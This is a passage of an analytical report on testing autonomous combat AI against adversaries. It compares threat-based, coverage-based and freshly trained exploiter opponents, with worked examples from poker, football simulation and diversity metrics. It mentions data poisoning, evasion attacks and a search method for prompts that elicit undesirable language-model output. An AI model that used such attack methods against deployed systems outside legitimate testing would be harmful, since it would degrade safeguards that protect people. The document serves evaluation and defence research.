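Withholding opponents stops developers from training against them, but it does not make the opponents look for the system's weaknesses. This hardly matters for image recognition, since a tank in a photograph does not try to fool the classifier, but it matters in air combat, where an enemy pilot will try to fool the system. A withheld opponent will do so only as well as its earlier training allows.

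The manual's instructions on simulation also call for accreditation of the test environment to focus on how faithfully it represents the US system's performance and "environmental considerations". They cover the enemy only indirectly, by requiring testers to follow Instruction 5000.61 and Manual 5000.102.

The manual's rules for live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is, do cover deliberate attacks. These tests must include "counter-AI techniques", among them data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and evasion (deceiving the system so that it fails at its task). The definition of evasion is broad enough that it might include a manoeuvre that reliably confuses an autonomous pilot, but the manual gives no procedure for finding one.

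These rules do not appear to have changed since 2024. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name, still showed both manuals with their December 2024 dates and no amendments. Instruction 5000.61 still had its September 2024 text in November 2025. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* also shows no revision up to April 2026, but this is weak evidence because the log omits the 2024 reissue of the instruction. Change is possible, since the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee's text for the fiscal 2027 defence bill, includes a section on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, though this may or may not affect the test manuals.

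### What the guidebook on autonomous systems advises

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems is advisory and covers machine learning, with no exception for reinforcement learning. It recommends adversarial testing, in which simulated enemy forces and AI probe a system for vulnerabilities. It advises testers to repeat the attacks regularly, vary them, and adapt them as they learn more about the system.

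This is more aggressive than running a fixed list of threat models, but the guidebook still calls for "realistic adversary AI". It also warns that a test may be less effective if its assumptions about adversary behaviour do not fully represent real threats. That warning applies to both scripted and learned opponents. Testers who use a scripted pilot that follows known doctrine assume the enemy will follow it too, while those who use a learned pilot assume the enemy could find and use the same tactics.

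The guidebook's table of problems and remedies also recommends adversarial testing for components whose inner workings testers cannot see and for systems that keep learning in service. The table does not list it as a remedy for test adequacy and coverage, which is understandable because the guidebook defines coverage as the range of input conditions under which people understand the system. An adequate test samples that range thoroughly. The guidebook lists enemy actions among the things to vary, alongside weather, terrain and background clutter.

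A representative sample of past weather is a reasonable guide to future weather. But a representative sample of an enemy's past behaviour is a worse guide to what it will do next, because an enemy looks for a system's weak spots and can choose a behaviour that the sample lacks.

Two of the remedies the table lists for adequacy come closer to a search for weaknesses. One is an automated search for outliers and for the boundaries of good performance. The other is testing after the military accepts the system, which includes attacks by red teams (people whose job is to make the system fail).

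### An enemy that adapts

The main objection to the threat-based view is that a validated threat model describes how the enemy fought before the new system existed. Doctrine for fighting human pilots may not reveal much about how the same force would fight a machine. Once the enemy finds a tactic that works, it will use that tactic more often. In the earlier calculation, the system lost about 4.7% of engagements when the enemy used the exploit 1% of the time, and it would lose 37% if the enemy used it half the time. Every aircraft running the same policy would have the same weakness, so the enemy would need to find it only once.

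The Defense Science Board found that the problem already affects conventional programmes. The threats that shape a system's requirements often differ from those in its operational test years later, and many weapons will stay in service longer than anyone can predict the threat. The board also gives three examples of how quickly AI systems may need updating:

- Software that recognizes major combat vehicles can go a long time without an update, because the vehicles change slowly. Current testing is generally adequate for it.
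- Systems that counter improvised bombs may need new capabilities within days or hours, because the people who build the bombs adapt.
- In electronic warfare, the two sides may adapt to each other faster than humans can react.

These examples suggest that threat-based testing works best when the outcome depends mostly on the enemy's equipment and worst when it depends mostly on tactics. Air combat depends on both. Both sides in Gavin and Bronz's drone experiment learned their tactics within hours, while a validated threat model can take years to produce. A real enemy would learn more slowly, since it cannot play thousands of practice engagements against a system it does not have, though capturing or copying the system would remove much of that obstacle.

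Defenders of the threat-based view can accept that enemies adapt and answer that intelligence and testing should continue throughout a system's life. The Defense Science Board recommends permanent threat-assessment teams that work with the Defense Intelligence Agency. If a threat exceeds what a programme planned for, officials should formally assess the risk, then either accept it or plan an upgrade. The Department of Defense's guidebook also recommends monitoring systems in service and sending red teams against them, partly because many serious failures are rare.

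This answer is reasonable, but anyone who gives it accepts much of the case for fresh opponents, because a red team that studies a finished system and looks for ways to beat it does much the same job. The remaining dispute is partly about whether the red team's attacks must be realistic and partly about when it should start. If it finds a weakness before acceptance, developers can retrain the system or the military can decline to buy it. After acceptance, the weakness is already in service, and the enemy may find it first. Waiting until after acceptance is easier to defend for software that developers can fix and retest within days.

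The answer also depends on how hard the red team tries, and the guidebook sets no minimum effort, so a report of no weaknesses might reflect a short search. Skilled people may also be hard to find. DOT&E, which plans to study the effects of recent cuts to the testing workforce, says the department needs more cyber red teams.

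## The view that opponents should cover the space of strategies

Nobody can list the tactics that enemy pilots will invent after they meet an autonomous opponent. People who hold the coverage view conclude that testers should hold the enemy's equipment fixed, choose opponents whose tactics cover as much as possible of what that equipment allows, and report which parts of the range they tried, rather than try to predict what pilots will invent.

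### The case for sampling widely

A wide sample of opponents stays useful when the enemy changes its doctrine, as long as the new tactics fall within the sample's range. It can also expose several weaknesses at once. A best response exploits whatever works best against the system, so a developer who fixes that weakness may know nothing about the next one. Testers can also choose a wide sample before they see the system and reuse it on a competitor's system, whereas an opponent trained to beat one system may be harmless to another. Balduzzi and colleagues argued in 2019 that researchers had put too little work into generating useful new opponents, for evaluation as well as training.

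A record of which strategies testers sampled is useful even when the sample has gaps. If the record shows that no opponent attacked from below 500 metres, the accrediting official can ask for more tests or restrict how the military uses the system. The official could not learn of that gap from a list of ten validated threat models.

But a coverage figure is easy to misread as a probability. Suppose testers sort opponents into 100 kinds and try 95 of them, and the system beats all 95. The system does not have a 95% chance of winning, because an enemy who discovers that one of the other five kinds works will keep using it. Testers also have to decide which differences between opponents count, because they cannot try every possible opponent.

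### Two ways in which opponents can differ

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* distinguishes behavioural diversity from response diversity. Opponents differ in behaviour if they reach different situations or act differently in them, and in response if they get different results against the same set of players.

Two simulated pilots might attack from different altitudes and still beat and lose to exactly the same systems, so they differ in behaviour but not in response. Two others might fly almost the same path, but one fires a second later and so beats systems that the other loses to. The paper gives the example of a maze, where a slight change in a policy can change the result completely.

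Most earlier measures capture only one of the two kinds of diversity, and their names can mislead. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) calculates its measure from scores, so it captures response diversity rather than behavioural diversity.

### Four measures, worked through

Measures of response start from a payoff matrix M, in which each row holds one opponent's scores against a set of reference players. A population's "gamescape", a term from Balduzzi and colleagues, is the set of all score rows it can produce by mixing its members. For rock, paper and scissors, the gamescape is a triangle with one throw at each corner. A second copy of scissors adds a row to the matrix but lands on an existing corner, so the triangle does not change.

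*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the formulas for four common measures. In the table, p is the population's equilibrium mixture, I is the identity matrix, Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Effective diversity | sum over all i, j of pᵢ × pⱼ × max(Mᵢⱼ, 0) | Average winning margin when two opponents drawn from the equilibrium mixture meet, with losses counted as zero |
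| Expected cardinality | trace of I − (MMᵀ + I)⁻¹ | Average size of a random selection that tends to leave out opponents with similar scores |
| Convex-hull enlargement | smallest squared distance between m and Mᵀβ, over all mixtures β | How far a new opponent's scores m lie from anything the existing opponents can achieve by mixing |
| Occupancy mismatch | D(ρ of new opponent, ρ of current mixture) | How much the new opponent changes the situations and actions that occur in play |

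In the last row, ρ is the occupancy measure, which is the share of time that play spends in each combination of situation and action, with later moments weighted less. D is any of a family of standard measures of the difference between two probability distributions.

Effective diversity is the easiest to calculate by hand. The payoff matrix for the three throws is:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
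| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

At equilibrium, each throw has probability 1/3, so each of the nine pairings has probability 1/9. Three pairings are wins worth one point, which makes the effective diversity 3/9, or 1/3. If a tester adds a second scissors, the two copies split the original's probability and get 1/6 each. Rock's wins over the two copies then contribute 2 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/9, the copies' wins over paper contribute another 1/9, and paper's win over rock still contributes 1/9. The effective diversity is therefore still 1/3.

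Perez Nieves and colleagues also discuss a game with a fourth strategy, which beats each of rock, paper and scissors by 0.4 points. The next table shows how each measure responds to a second scissors and to this fourth strategy. The last two measures score an addition rather than a whole population, so they have no starting value. For the occupancy mismatch, D is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

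| Measure | Three throws | Second scissors added | Fourth strategy added instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective diversity | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Expected cardinality | 1.5 | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| Convex-hull enlargement | – | 0 | 0.48 |
| Occupancy mismatch | – | 0.67 | 1 |

Effective diversity handles the duplicate correctly but falls to zero when the strongest opponent is added, because the equilibrium then puts all its weight on that opponent. A tester would most want this opponent, because it wins 0.4 points a round even against a system that throws each shape a third of the time. Perez Nieves and colleagues use the game to show that a training method built on effective diversity can stop without finding the fourth strategy.

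The duplicate raises expected cardinality slightly but scores high on occupancy mismatch, which, as Yao and colleagues point out, compares a new opponent with the current mixture rather than with each member. "Always scissors" differs greatly from an even mix of the three throws, even if the population already contains that strategy. A tester who relied on occupancy mismatch alone could therefore keep adding copies and recording progress.

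Convex-hull enlargement does best on these two cases. But Yao and colleagues warn that rewarding a larger gamescape can encourage an opponent to lose on purpose, since unusual losses also count as different scores. They also prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a population less exploitable.

### Searching cell by cell

Quality-diversity search looks for examples that are both varied and damaging. A common version, MAP-Elites, works roughly as follows when testers use it to look for weaknesses:

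1. Choose a few descriptors, which are measurable features such as an opponent's average altitude and speed.
2. Divide the range of each descriptor into bands, so that together they form a grid of cells.
3. Generate some opponents or situations at random, run each against the system, and put it in the cell that matches its descriptors.
4. Pick one from the grid, change it slightly and run the new version. Keep it if its cell is empty or if it does more damage than the current occupant.
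5. Repeat step 4 until the budget runs out, then report the share of cells filled and the damage in each.

When the search keeps the most damaging example in each cell, better opponents soon replace those that merely lose in a novel way. The kept examples are also good starting points for the search, because a small change to one may produce another damaging example in a neighbouring cell.

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) applied a search of this kind, called MADRID, to TiZero. This agent plays full eleven-a-side matches in a football simulator and had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster. MADRID varied the starting positions of the ball and 20 players, then let play run for 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. The descriptors were the ball's two coordinates, with the pitch divided into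 160 cells. MADRID kept a separate grid for each of 51 reference policies (48 versions of TiZero saved during training and the simulator's three built-in bots), or 8,160 cells in all.

From each starting position, a reference policy played against TiZero, and TiZero also played against itself. A goal counted as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0. The estimated regret was the reference policy's score minus TiZero's self-play score from the same side, averaged over four repetitions. If a weaker policy does better than TiZero from the same position, TiZero has probably made a mistake there. The true regret could be larger, because a perfect player might do better than any of the 51 reference policies.

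In random positions, the average estimate was slightly below zero because TiZero was stronger than the reference policies. In the positions that MADRID collected, a weaker policy outperformed TiZero about 90% of the time and scored against it about 70% of the time. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried filling the same grid with new random positions instead of altering the damaging ones. This worked about as well as MADRID at first but worse later, so variety alone does not explain MADRID's success.

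The recordings showed TiZero passing to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shooting into its own goal for no apparent reason. It also always sprinted and tried to block attackers rather than tackle them, so an attacker who ran slowly could get past three defenders and score. A developer can act on findings like these more easily than on a single win rate.

The 90% does not estimate how often TiZero makes mistakes in a match, because MADRID selected positions where TiZero does badly. MADRID could also put players almost anywhere, so some of the positions may never arise in normal play. Four repetitions are few for a game with this much randomness, and the results in some cells are probably due to luck. A full grid would show only that the ball had started in every part of the pitch, which accounts for two of the 42 coordinates in each starting position.

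*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) also applies the method outside games, to find varied prompts that make language models produce undesirable output.

### When behaviour depends on the other side

Descriptors are harder to choose for opponents than for starting positions. In a cat-and-mouse game, for example, a mouse that meets a slow cat may never have to dodge. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* that a player in such a game has no behaviour descriptor of its own, because what it does depends on whom it faces.

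Their algorithm evolves the two sides of a game in turn. After each generation, it picks 50 players for the other side to face next. An earlier version picked players whose games looked different. In the new version, every candidate plays the 50 previous opponents and ranks them by how well it did against each. The algorithm groups candidates with similar rankings and keeps the best one from each group, which amounts to selecting for response diversity.

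Anne and colleagues compared these methods, along with random selection and a fourth method, on Pong and two chasing games. One of their measures, "expertise", is close to what a tester needs. To calculate it, they find the best score that any member of the set achieves against each opposing player in a large pool, then take the lowest of these scores. If the pool contains possible systems under test, the result is the set's best score against the system it tests least well. A low value can mean that the set is poor or that one of the systems is very good.

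A score above 0.5 counts as a win. In the cat-and-mouse game, sets of cats picked by ranking had a median expertise of 0.81, compared with 0.47 for sets picked by behaviour and 0.48 for sets picked at random. So in a typical run of selection by behaviour or at random, at least one mouse escaped every cat in the set. Overall, selecting by behaviour was no better than selecting at random.

Anne and colleagues also calculated each set's coverage, the share of ranking groups it filled. Coverage did not track expertise. In the game with two pursuers and two evaders, randomly selected pursuers covered 55% of the groups and had an expertise of 0.49, while those picked by ranking covered 52% and had an expertise of 0.58. The games were simple and the neural networks small, so the result may not apply to air combat, but it is a reason not to use coverage alone.

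### Grouping opponents by what beats them

Another option is to divide the space into regions in which the same counter-strategy wins, and take opponents from every region. This is easy to see in Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. Either player may then bet one more chip, and the other must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

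A sensible second player has only two choices to make: how often to bluff with a jack after the first player checks, and how often to call a bet with a queen. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) plots these two probabilities along the sides of a square, so that every point is a possible opponent. It divides the square into six regions, each with its own winning counter-strategy. Equilibrium play is the point where both probabilities are one third. The second player then wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, according to *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker agents.

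The boundaries follow from the first player's three decisions:

- With a jack, bluff if the opponent calls with a queen less than a third of the time.
- With a queen, call a bet if the opponent bluffs more than a third of the time.
- With a king, bet if the opponent calls more often than it bluffs. Otherwise check and wait for a bluff.

The first rule comes from comparing bluffing with checking. Checking with a jack loses one chip whether the opponent holds the queen or the king. A bluff loses two chips to a king. Against a queen, it wins one chip if the opponent folds and loses two if the opponent calls, so it averages 1 − 3c chips, where c is the probability of a call. Since the two cards are equally likely, bluffing is better on average than checking when c is below one third.

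Suppose the system under test always bluffs with a jack, always calls with a queen and never opens with a bet when it holds a king. This is the right counter-strategy against opponents who bluff a lot and rarely call. If a tester used a thousand different opponents of this kind, none would win as much as 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, so the system would look at least as good as a perfect player. But an opponent that never bluffs and always calls would win half a chip per hand, so the adequacy gap is more than 0.44 chips.

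One opponent from each region would reveal the problem, though perhaps not its size. An opponent that bluffs 30% of the time and calls 40% of the time is in the same region as the one that never bluffs and always calls, but it wins only 0.1 chips per hand. Testers would still need to search within each region for the most damaging opponent.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues used the map to choose six training opponents and then six unseen ones, one from each region. For two larger games, they rewarded each new opponent for acting differently from the average of the earlier ones, which is a return to behavioural diversity. Nobody has such a map for air combat. Testers could approximate one by playing every opponent against a library of counter-tactics and grouping the opponents by which counter-tactic works best, but the groups would depend on which counter-tactics the library contains.

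### What a coverage figure depends on

The share of cells filled depends on the descriptors. Suppose 80 opponents each occupy a different cell in a grid of ten altitude bands and ten speed bands, which gives 80% coverage. If the testers add a third descriptor with ten bands, such as the range at which the opponent first fires, the grid has 1,000 cells and the same 80 opponents fill 8% of them. A developer who wants a high figure can choose a few coarse descriptors, and the opponents can then fill a cell but miss a weakness that depends on anything else.

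Response measures depend on the reference systems that opponents are scored against. Against "always rock", a player that always throws rock and a player that throws each shape a third of the time both average zero, so they look identical. Adding "always paper" as a second reference separates them. If the only reference is the system under test, each opponent has a single score, and the gamescape shrinks to the range between the lowest and highest scores. Testers therefore need other reference systems, and ones from the same training run may share blind spots.

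Expected cardinality also depends on the scoring scale. If a win in rock-paper-scissors counts as half a point instead of one, the expected cardinality of the three throws falls from 1.5 to 0.86. A required minimum therefore means little unless the scoring rule is also specified.

Removing opponents that seem to add nothing is also risky. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that looks inferior may be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed. In a population of rock and paper, rock looks useless because it never wins, but it is the best response to a player who mostly plays scissors.

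## The view that a new opponent should be trained against the finished system

Testers can freeze the finished system and train a new opponent solely to beat it, instead of predicting the enemy or sampling possible tactics. If this opponent scores much higher against the system than any opponent in the test population, the population was inadequate.

### The case for a fresh opponent

On this view, a test should estimate W, the best score any permitted opponent can get. A list of validated threats gives a good estimate only if intelligence officers predict the enemy's tactics correctly, and a varied population does so only if testers vary the right features. A new opponent trained against the finished system doesn't depend on either judgment, because training pushes it towards whatever the system handles badly. If it succeeds, the result is also hard to dispute, since testers can run the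 opponent again and show developers the recordings.

Testing against fixed opponents can miss a game-playing program's weaknesses. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write components of game-playing programs and kept those that scored well against a series of fixed opponents. One component guessed the opponent's hidden cards from its moves. Adding it raised the program's exploitability in six-card Leduc poker from 0.91 to 1.21. An opponent can make such guesses wrong by playing deceptively, which the fixed opponents presumably did not do.

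*PokaiTrainer* (2026), a study of agents for competitive Pokémon battles, reports a similar case. One version of the agent broke even against fixed opponents, but an opponent that could consult the agent's strategy exploited it in every mode of play.

The same study shows why testers should freeze exactly the version that will enter service. The informed opponent gained 0.0004 per decision, on a scale from −1 to 1, against the main agent's full random mixture of moves, but 0.117 when the agent always played its most likely move. Developers who remove the randomness after the test, perhaps to make an aircraft more predictable for its own side, could therefore make the aircraft much easier to beat.

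### Exact exploitability in small games

Suppose a player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. We can find the best response by calculating what each pure throw would earn on average against this player.

| Opponent always throws | Points from rock (50%) | Points from paper (25%) | Points from scissors (25%) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
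| Paper | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best response is to throw paper every time, because mixing in other throws would lower the average score. Since the value of the game is 0, the player's exploitability is 0.25 points a round.

Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum under constraints, gives the same answer. The unknowns are the opponent's probabilities r, p and s, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. Maximizing 0r + 0.25p − 0.25s gives p = 1. In a game with several moves, the unknowns become the probabilities of whole sequences of the opponent's moves.

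The other exact method is to trace every course the game could take:

1. Follow each possible course of play to its end, and record how likely chance and the system's policy make it.
2. Multiply the opponent's final score by that probability.
3. Work backwards. At each of the opponent's decisions, group the situations it cannot tell apart, add up the scores for each action across the group, and keep the best action.
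4. At chance events and the system's own decisions, add up the branches.

The total at the start of the game is the best response's average score. Step 3 matters because the opponent cannot see everything. In Kuhn poker, the three-card game described earlier, suppose the system plays second, always bets with a king, and bluffs with a jack half the time. Its opponent holds the queen, checks, and faces a bet. The probability that the system holds a jack and bluffs is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability that it holds a king and bets is 0.5. Calling wins two chips from a jack and loses two to a king, which contributes 0.25 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 to the average score. Folding loses one chip either way, which contributes −0.75, so the best response is to call, even though calling usually loses.

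Researchers can now calculate exact exploitability in fairly large games. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, did so for games with up to 29 billion states. The calculation has to use the game's real rules, because mistakes in a learned model could hide an agent's weaknesses. *NashDreamer* (2026), which describes an agent that learns its own model of a game, computes best responses in the true game rather than in that model.

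### What exact calculation revealed about poker programs

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states. A computer that checked three billion a second would need ten years. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut this to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72. Most of the saving came from organizing the calculation around what both players can see. The computer then looked up the system's strategy once for each public situation, instead of once for each of the up to 1,326 hands the other player might hold. They also treated hands that differ only in suit as the same where this made no difference to play.

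The table shows their results for programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The units are thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, first version | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean, second version | −1 | 141 |
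| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper ranked first in the competition, although three of the programs it beat or tied were less exploitable. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by only 9 and won the event for the highest total winnings, but it was almost three times as exploitable as the first Hyperborean. A test that used the other competitors as its population would have revealed little about these differences in exploitability.

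Johanson and colleagues also found a form of overfitting. The programs trained on a simplified game that lumped similar hands together. As training continued, their exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the full game it fell at first and then slowly rose. A developer who measured only the simplified game would have wrongly concluded that the later training was making the programs harder to exploit in the full game. The same could happen with a pilot that trains in a simplified flight simulator.

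### Local best response

For the far larger no-limit form of the game, in which players choose how much to bet, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed a cheap substitute called local best response. It plays ordinary hands against the frozen program and chooses each action as follows:

1. Keep a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold, and update these probabilities after each of its actions by asking how likely it was to take that action with each hand.
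2. For each bet under consideration, ask how often the program would fold.
3. Calculate the average winnings from each action, on the assumption that nobody bets again afterwards.
4. Take the best action, or fold if none has a positive value.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and local best response evaluates a bet of 10 more. The program would fold 60% of the time, and local best response would win 30% of the hands in which the program called. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 5.6 chips. If checking wins half the time, it is worth 5 chips, so the bet is better.

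Testers can run local best response without access to the poker program's internal workings, but they must be able to find out what it would do with hands it does not hold. For an autonomous aircraft, they would need to find out how it would respond to sensor readings it never received. Local best response never sees the program's actual cards and plays only legal moves, so its average winnings cannot exceed those of a true best response, apart from sampling error.

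Lisý and Bowling tested local best response against leading competition programs, including Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. In every match among that year's top three, the winning margin was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response won at least 3,180 thousandths per hand from every competition program they tested, more than four times what each would have lost by folding every hand.

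The table shows how much the result depended on the settings. "Full-card" is another program, which distinguishes every hand but considers only a few bet sizes. In the rows marked "last two rounds", local best response only checked or called in the earlier rounds.

| Options for local best response | Slumbot | Act1 | Full-card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only, all rounds | 522 | 407 | −424 |
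| Two bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

More options should never hurt a perfect player, but they hurt local best response because it looks only one action ahead. When it could bet from the start, it bet too much too early and won only 763 from Slumbot. Against the full-card program, it lost 536 when limited to two bet sizes, although a true best response with the same limit wins 90. With more bet sizes, local best response won 2,403. A tester who stopped after the second row would have judged safe a program that loses more than two big blinds a hand.

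### Learned opponents

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb that makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network that learns which positions are promising, and they searched deeper. At each decision, their exploiter samples hidden situations that fit its observations, with probabilities derived from the system's policy. It then simulates many continuations and trains the network on the results.

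This requires a copy of the policy to consult during the search, and a simulator that can start from any position. Timbers and colleagues withheld the real hidden state from the search because an exploiter that could see it might score higher than the true best response, and its score would no longer be a lower bound on exploitability. Testers of an air-combat system face the same risk if the simulator gives the enemy perfect knowledge of the system's position.

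The learned exploiter and local best response missed different weaknesses. In a simplified no-limit poker game, the learned exploiter found 99% of the exploitability of a player that acts at random, and local best response found 65%. Against a player that always calls, the learned exploiter found 69%, and local best response found 99% because its rule of thumb that nobody bets again was almost exactly right.

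The method was less successful in chess, where it beat a version of Timbers and colleagues' program from early in its training but not later versions. They suspect that the exploiter never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. The chess program could not beat the public program Stockfish above level 5, so better opponents than the failed exploiter were probably already available. This is a good reason to run existing opponents alongside newly trained ones.

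Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) instead combine a short search with a model of the opponent, which can approximate a best response in large games.

The simplest approach is ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs only many games against the frozen system. Dewey and colleagues used it on the three-player version of their Liar's Poker agent, Solly. They froze Solly at successive stages of its training and, at each stage, trained a separate exploiter for each seat against two copies of Solly. The exploiters won about 1 unit a round from the earliest version and about 0.25 from later ones, with no real difference between seats. The maximum is 2, for a player who wins every round with a successful bid.

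Every exploiter trained for a million steps, so the fall from 1 to 0.25 is reasonable evidence that Solly became harder to exploit, at least by this method. But Solly had trained on billions of hands, and an exploiter with less than a thousandth of that experience still won, since 0.25 is above the zero that three copies of Solly would average against each other.

| Method | What testers need from the system | What limits it |
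|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | Its action probabilities in every situation | The size of the game |
| Local best response | Its action probabilities for every hand it might hold at each point reached | It looks only one action ahead |
| Learned best response with search | A copy to consult during the search | It may never find a winning line to learn from |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only games against it | It has to find exploits by trial and error |

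None of these methods uses the system's weights (the numbers inside its neural network) directly, although whoever runs a copy usually has them. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) train a second network that takes the system's weights as input and produces an approximate best response. Their method handles continuous actions, which they note are common in military simulations and wargames.

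### How researchers evaluate poker programs now

Poker researchers still rely heavily on fixed opponents when a game is too large to calculate exploitability exactly. *BluffJAX* (2026), a set of game environments for training agents, reports exploitability for two small poker games and results against pre-trained opponents for larger ones. Fan and Farina also used matches instead of exploitability for no-limit hold'em, where their agent beat Slumbot by 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands. Slumbot is a common benchmark, even though local best response won about 4,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand against its 2016 version.

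Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, used both kinds of test. Their no-limit program matched Slumbot over 900,000 hands, and local best response scored −1,623 against it. That score is a big improvement on the programs of 2016, but it does not put a useful limit on the program's exploitability, because local best response would have lost only 750 by folding every hand.

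Another option is to measure exploitability exactly in part of the game. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) does this for no-limit poker endgames that begin after the fourth shared card. Testers might do something similar for the last few seconds of a simulated engagement, but they would miss an opponent that wins by steering the system into a bad position earlier.

### Cost and the quality of the search

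With 56 bet sizes, local best response can need about 74,000 times as much computing as an ordinary hand, because it may have to query the program about all 1,326 hands after every possible bet. It needs about 57 times as much for programs that work out their play for all hands at once. Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialized AI chips for a day on each of their larger experiments. In Leduc poker, their method took 150 seconds to approximate a result that can be calculated exactly in 30 millionths of a second. Developers would also have to repeat the search whenever they retrained the system, since the old exploiter may no longer work.

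Training a new opponent can take little computing. Dewey and colleagues' exploiters were small networks, and Gavin and Bronz trained both sides of their drone chase on one desktop computer in an afternoon. Even using 68 chips for a day costs little compared with buying a combat aircraft. The objection that training takes too much time or money is stronger when the simulator is slow or the test uses real hardware.

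A more serious problem is that measured exploitability depends on the quality of the search. Sometimes a poor search is easy to spot. In a resource-allocation game called Blotto, Kubíček and colleagues measured negative exploitability for some strategies. True exploitability can't be negative, so their trained opponents had failed to find the best response. When a system can play both sides, testers can avoid negative estimates by including a copy of it among the candidate opponents, since the copy breaks even on average. But if a search finds only half of the weakness, the estimate is still positive, so its sign doesn't reveal the error.

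Another objection is that the worst case is too pessimistic. Johanson and colleagues doubted that an adversary who didn't know a program's complete strategy in advance could win the full amount they had calculated. Testers can limit what the exploiter knows and how long it trains, but the result then measures only exploitability by an opponent with those limits.

### Teams and games that are not zero-sum

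With more than two players, researchers usually ask how much each player could gain by changing its policy while everyone else's stays fixed. Fan and Farina define exploitability as the average of these gains, while Martin and Sandholm define it as the sum. If both players in rock-paper-scissors throw rock half the time and split the rest evenly between paper and scissors, each could gain 0.25 points, so the exploitability is 0.25 by the first definition and 0.5 by the second. Anyone who quotes a figure in an accreditation document would have to say which definition they used.

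Neither definition works well for teams, because teammates can change their tactics together. Suppose a defending drone always guards the north side of a base, two attackers always approach from the north, and it takes both of them to break through an unguarded side. If only one attacker switches to the south, it fails, so neither can gain alone. The measured exploitability is therefore zero, even though the attackers would win every time if both switched.

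Testers can avoid this by treating the enemy team as one player and training its members together. They then have to decide how much the members can tell one another. In Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two "peasants" play against a "landlord", the peasants share a goal but cannot see each other's cards. A single player who saw both hands would be a stronger opponent than the rules allow. If the system under test is also a team, the standard formulas count what its own members could gain by playing better as well as what an enemy could do to it.

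Players can even gain from acting alike without any agreement. Dewey and colleagues put Solly at a table with two copies of OpenAI's o3, whose predictable bids revealed their hands. The copy that bid right after its twin won 15 points per 100 rounds, while the twin lost 12 and Solly lost 3, although Solly had beaten o3 one against one. They call this a subtle form of collusion, and point out that an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a minimum score when there are three or more players.

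When a game is not zero-sum, the opponent's best strategy may not be the one that harms the system most. Suppose an enemy pilot can either withdraw, which harms neither side, or ram the autonomous aircraft, which destroys both aircraft. A pilot who values aircraft and crew will withdraw, so that pilot's best response does no damage, whereas one who cares only about destroying the system will ram it.

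Testers can make the game zero-sum by rewarding the exploiter only for harm to the system. This gives a true worst case, but it assumes an enemy with no regard for its own losses. If testers instead reward the exploiter for achieving what they believe the enemy wants, they again need an intelligence assessment, of the enemy's aims rather than its tactics.

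## Whether a more varied population finds more weaknesses

People who hold the coverage view expect varied opponents to expose more of a system's weaknesses than similar ones do. People who prefer fresh opponents doubt this, because an opponent can differ from all the others without being good at beating the system. Most of the relevant research is about training, where variety is usually meant to bring a population closer to perfect play. Some of the results also apply to testing, but some measures that suit training would mislead a tester.

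### Why varied scores can mislead

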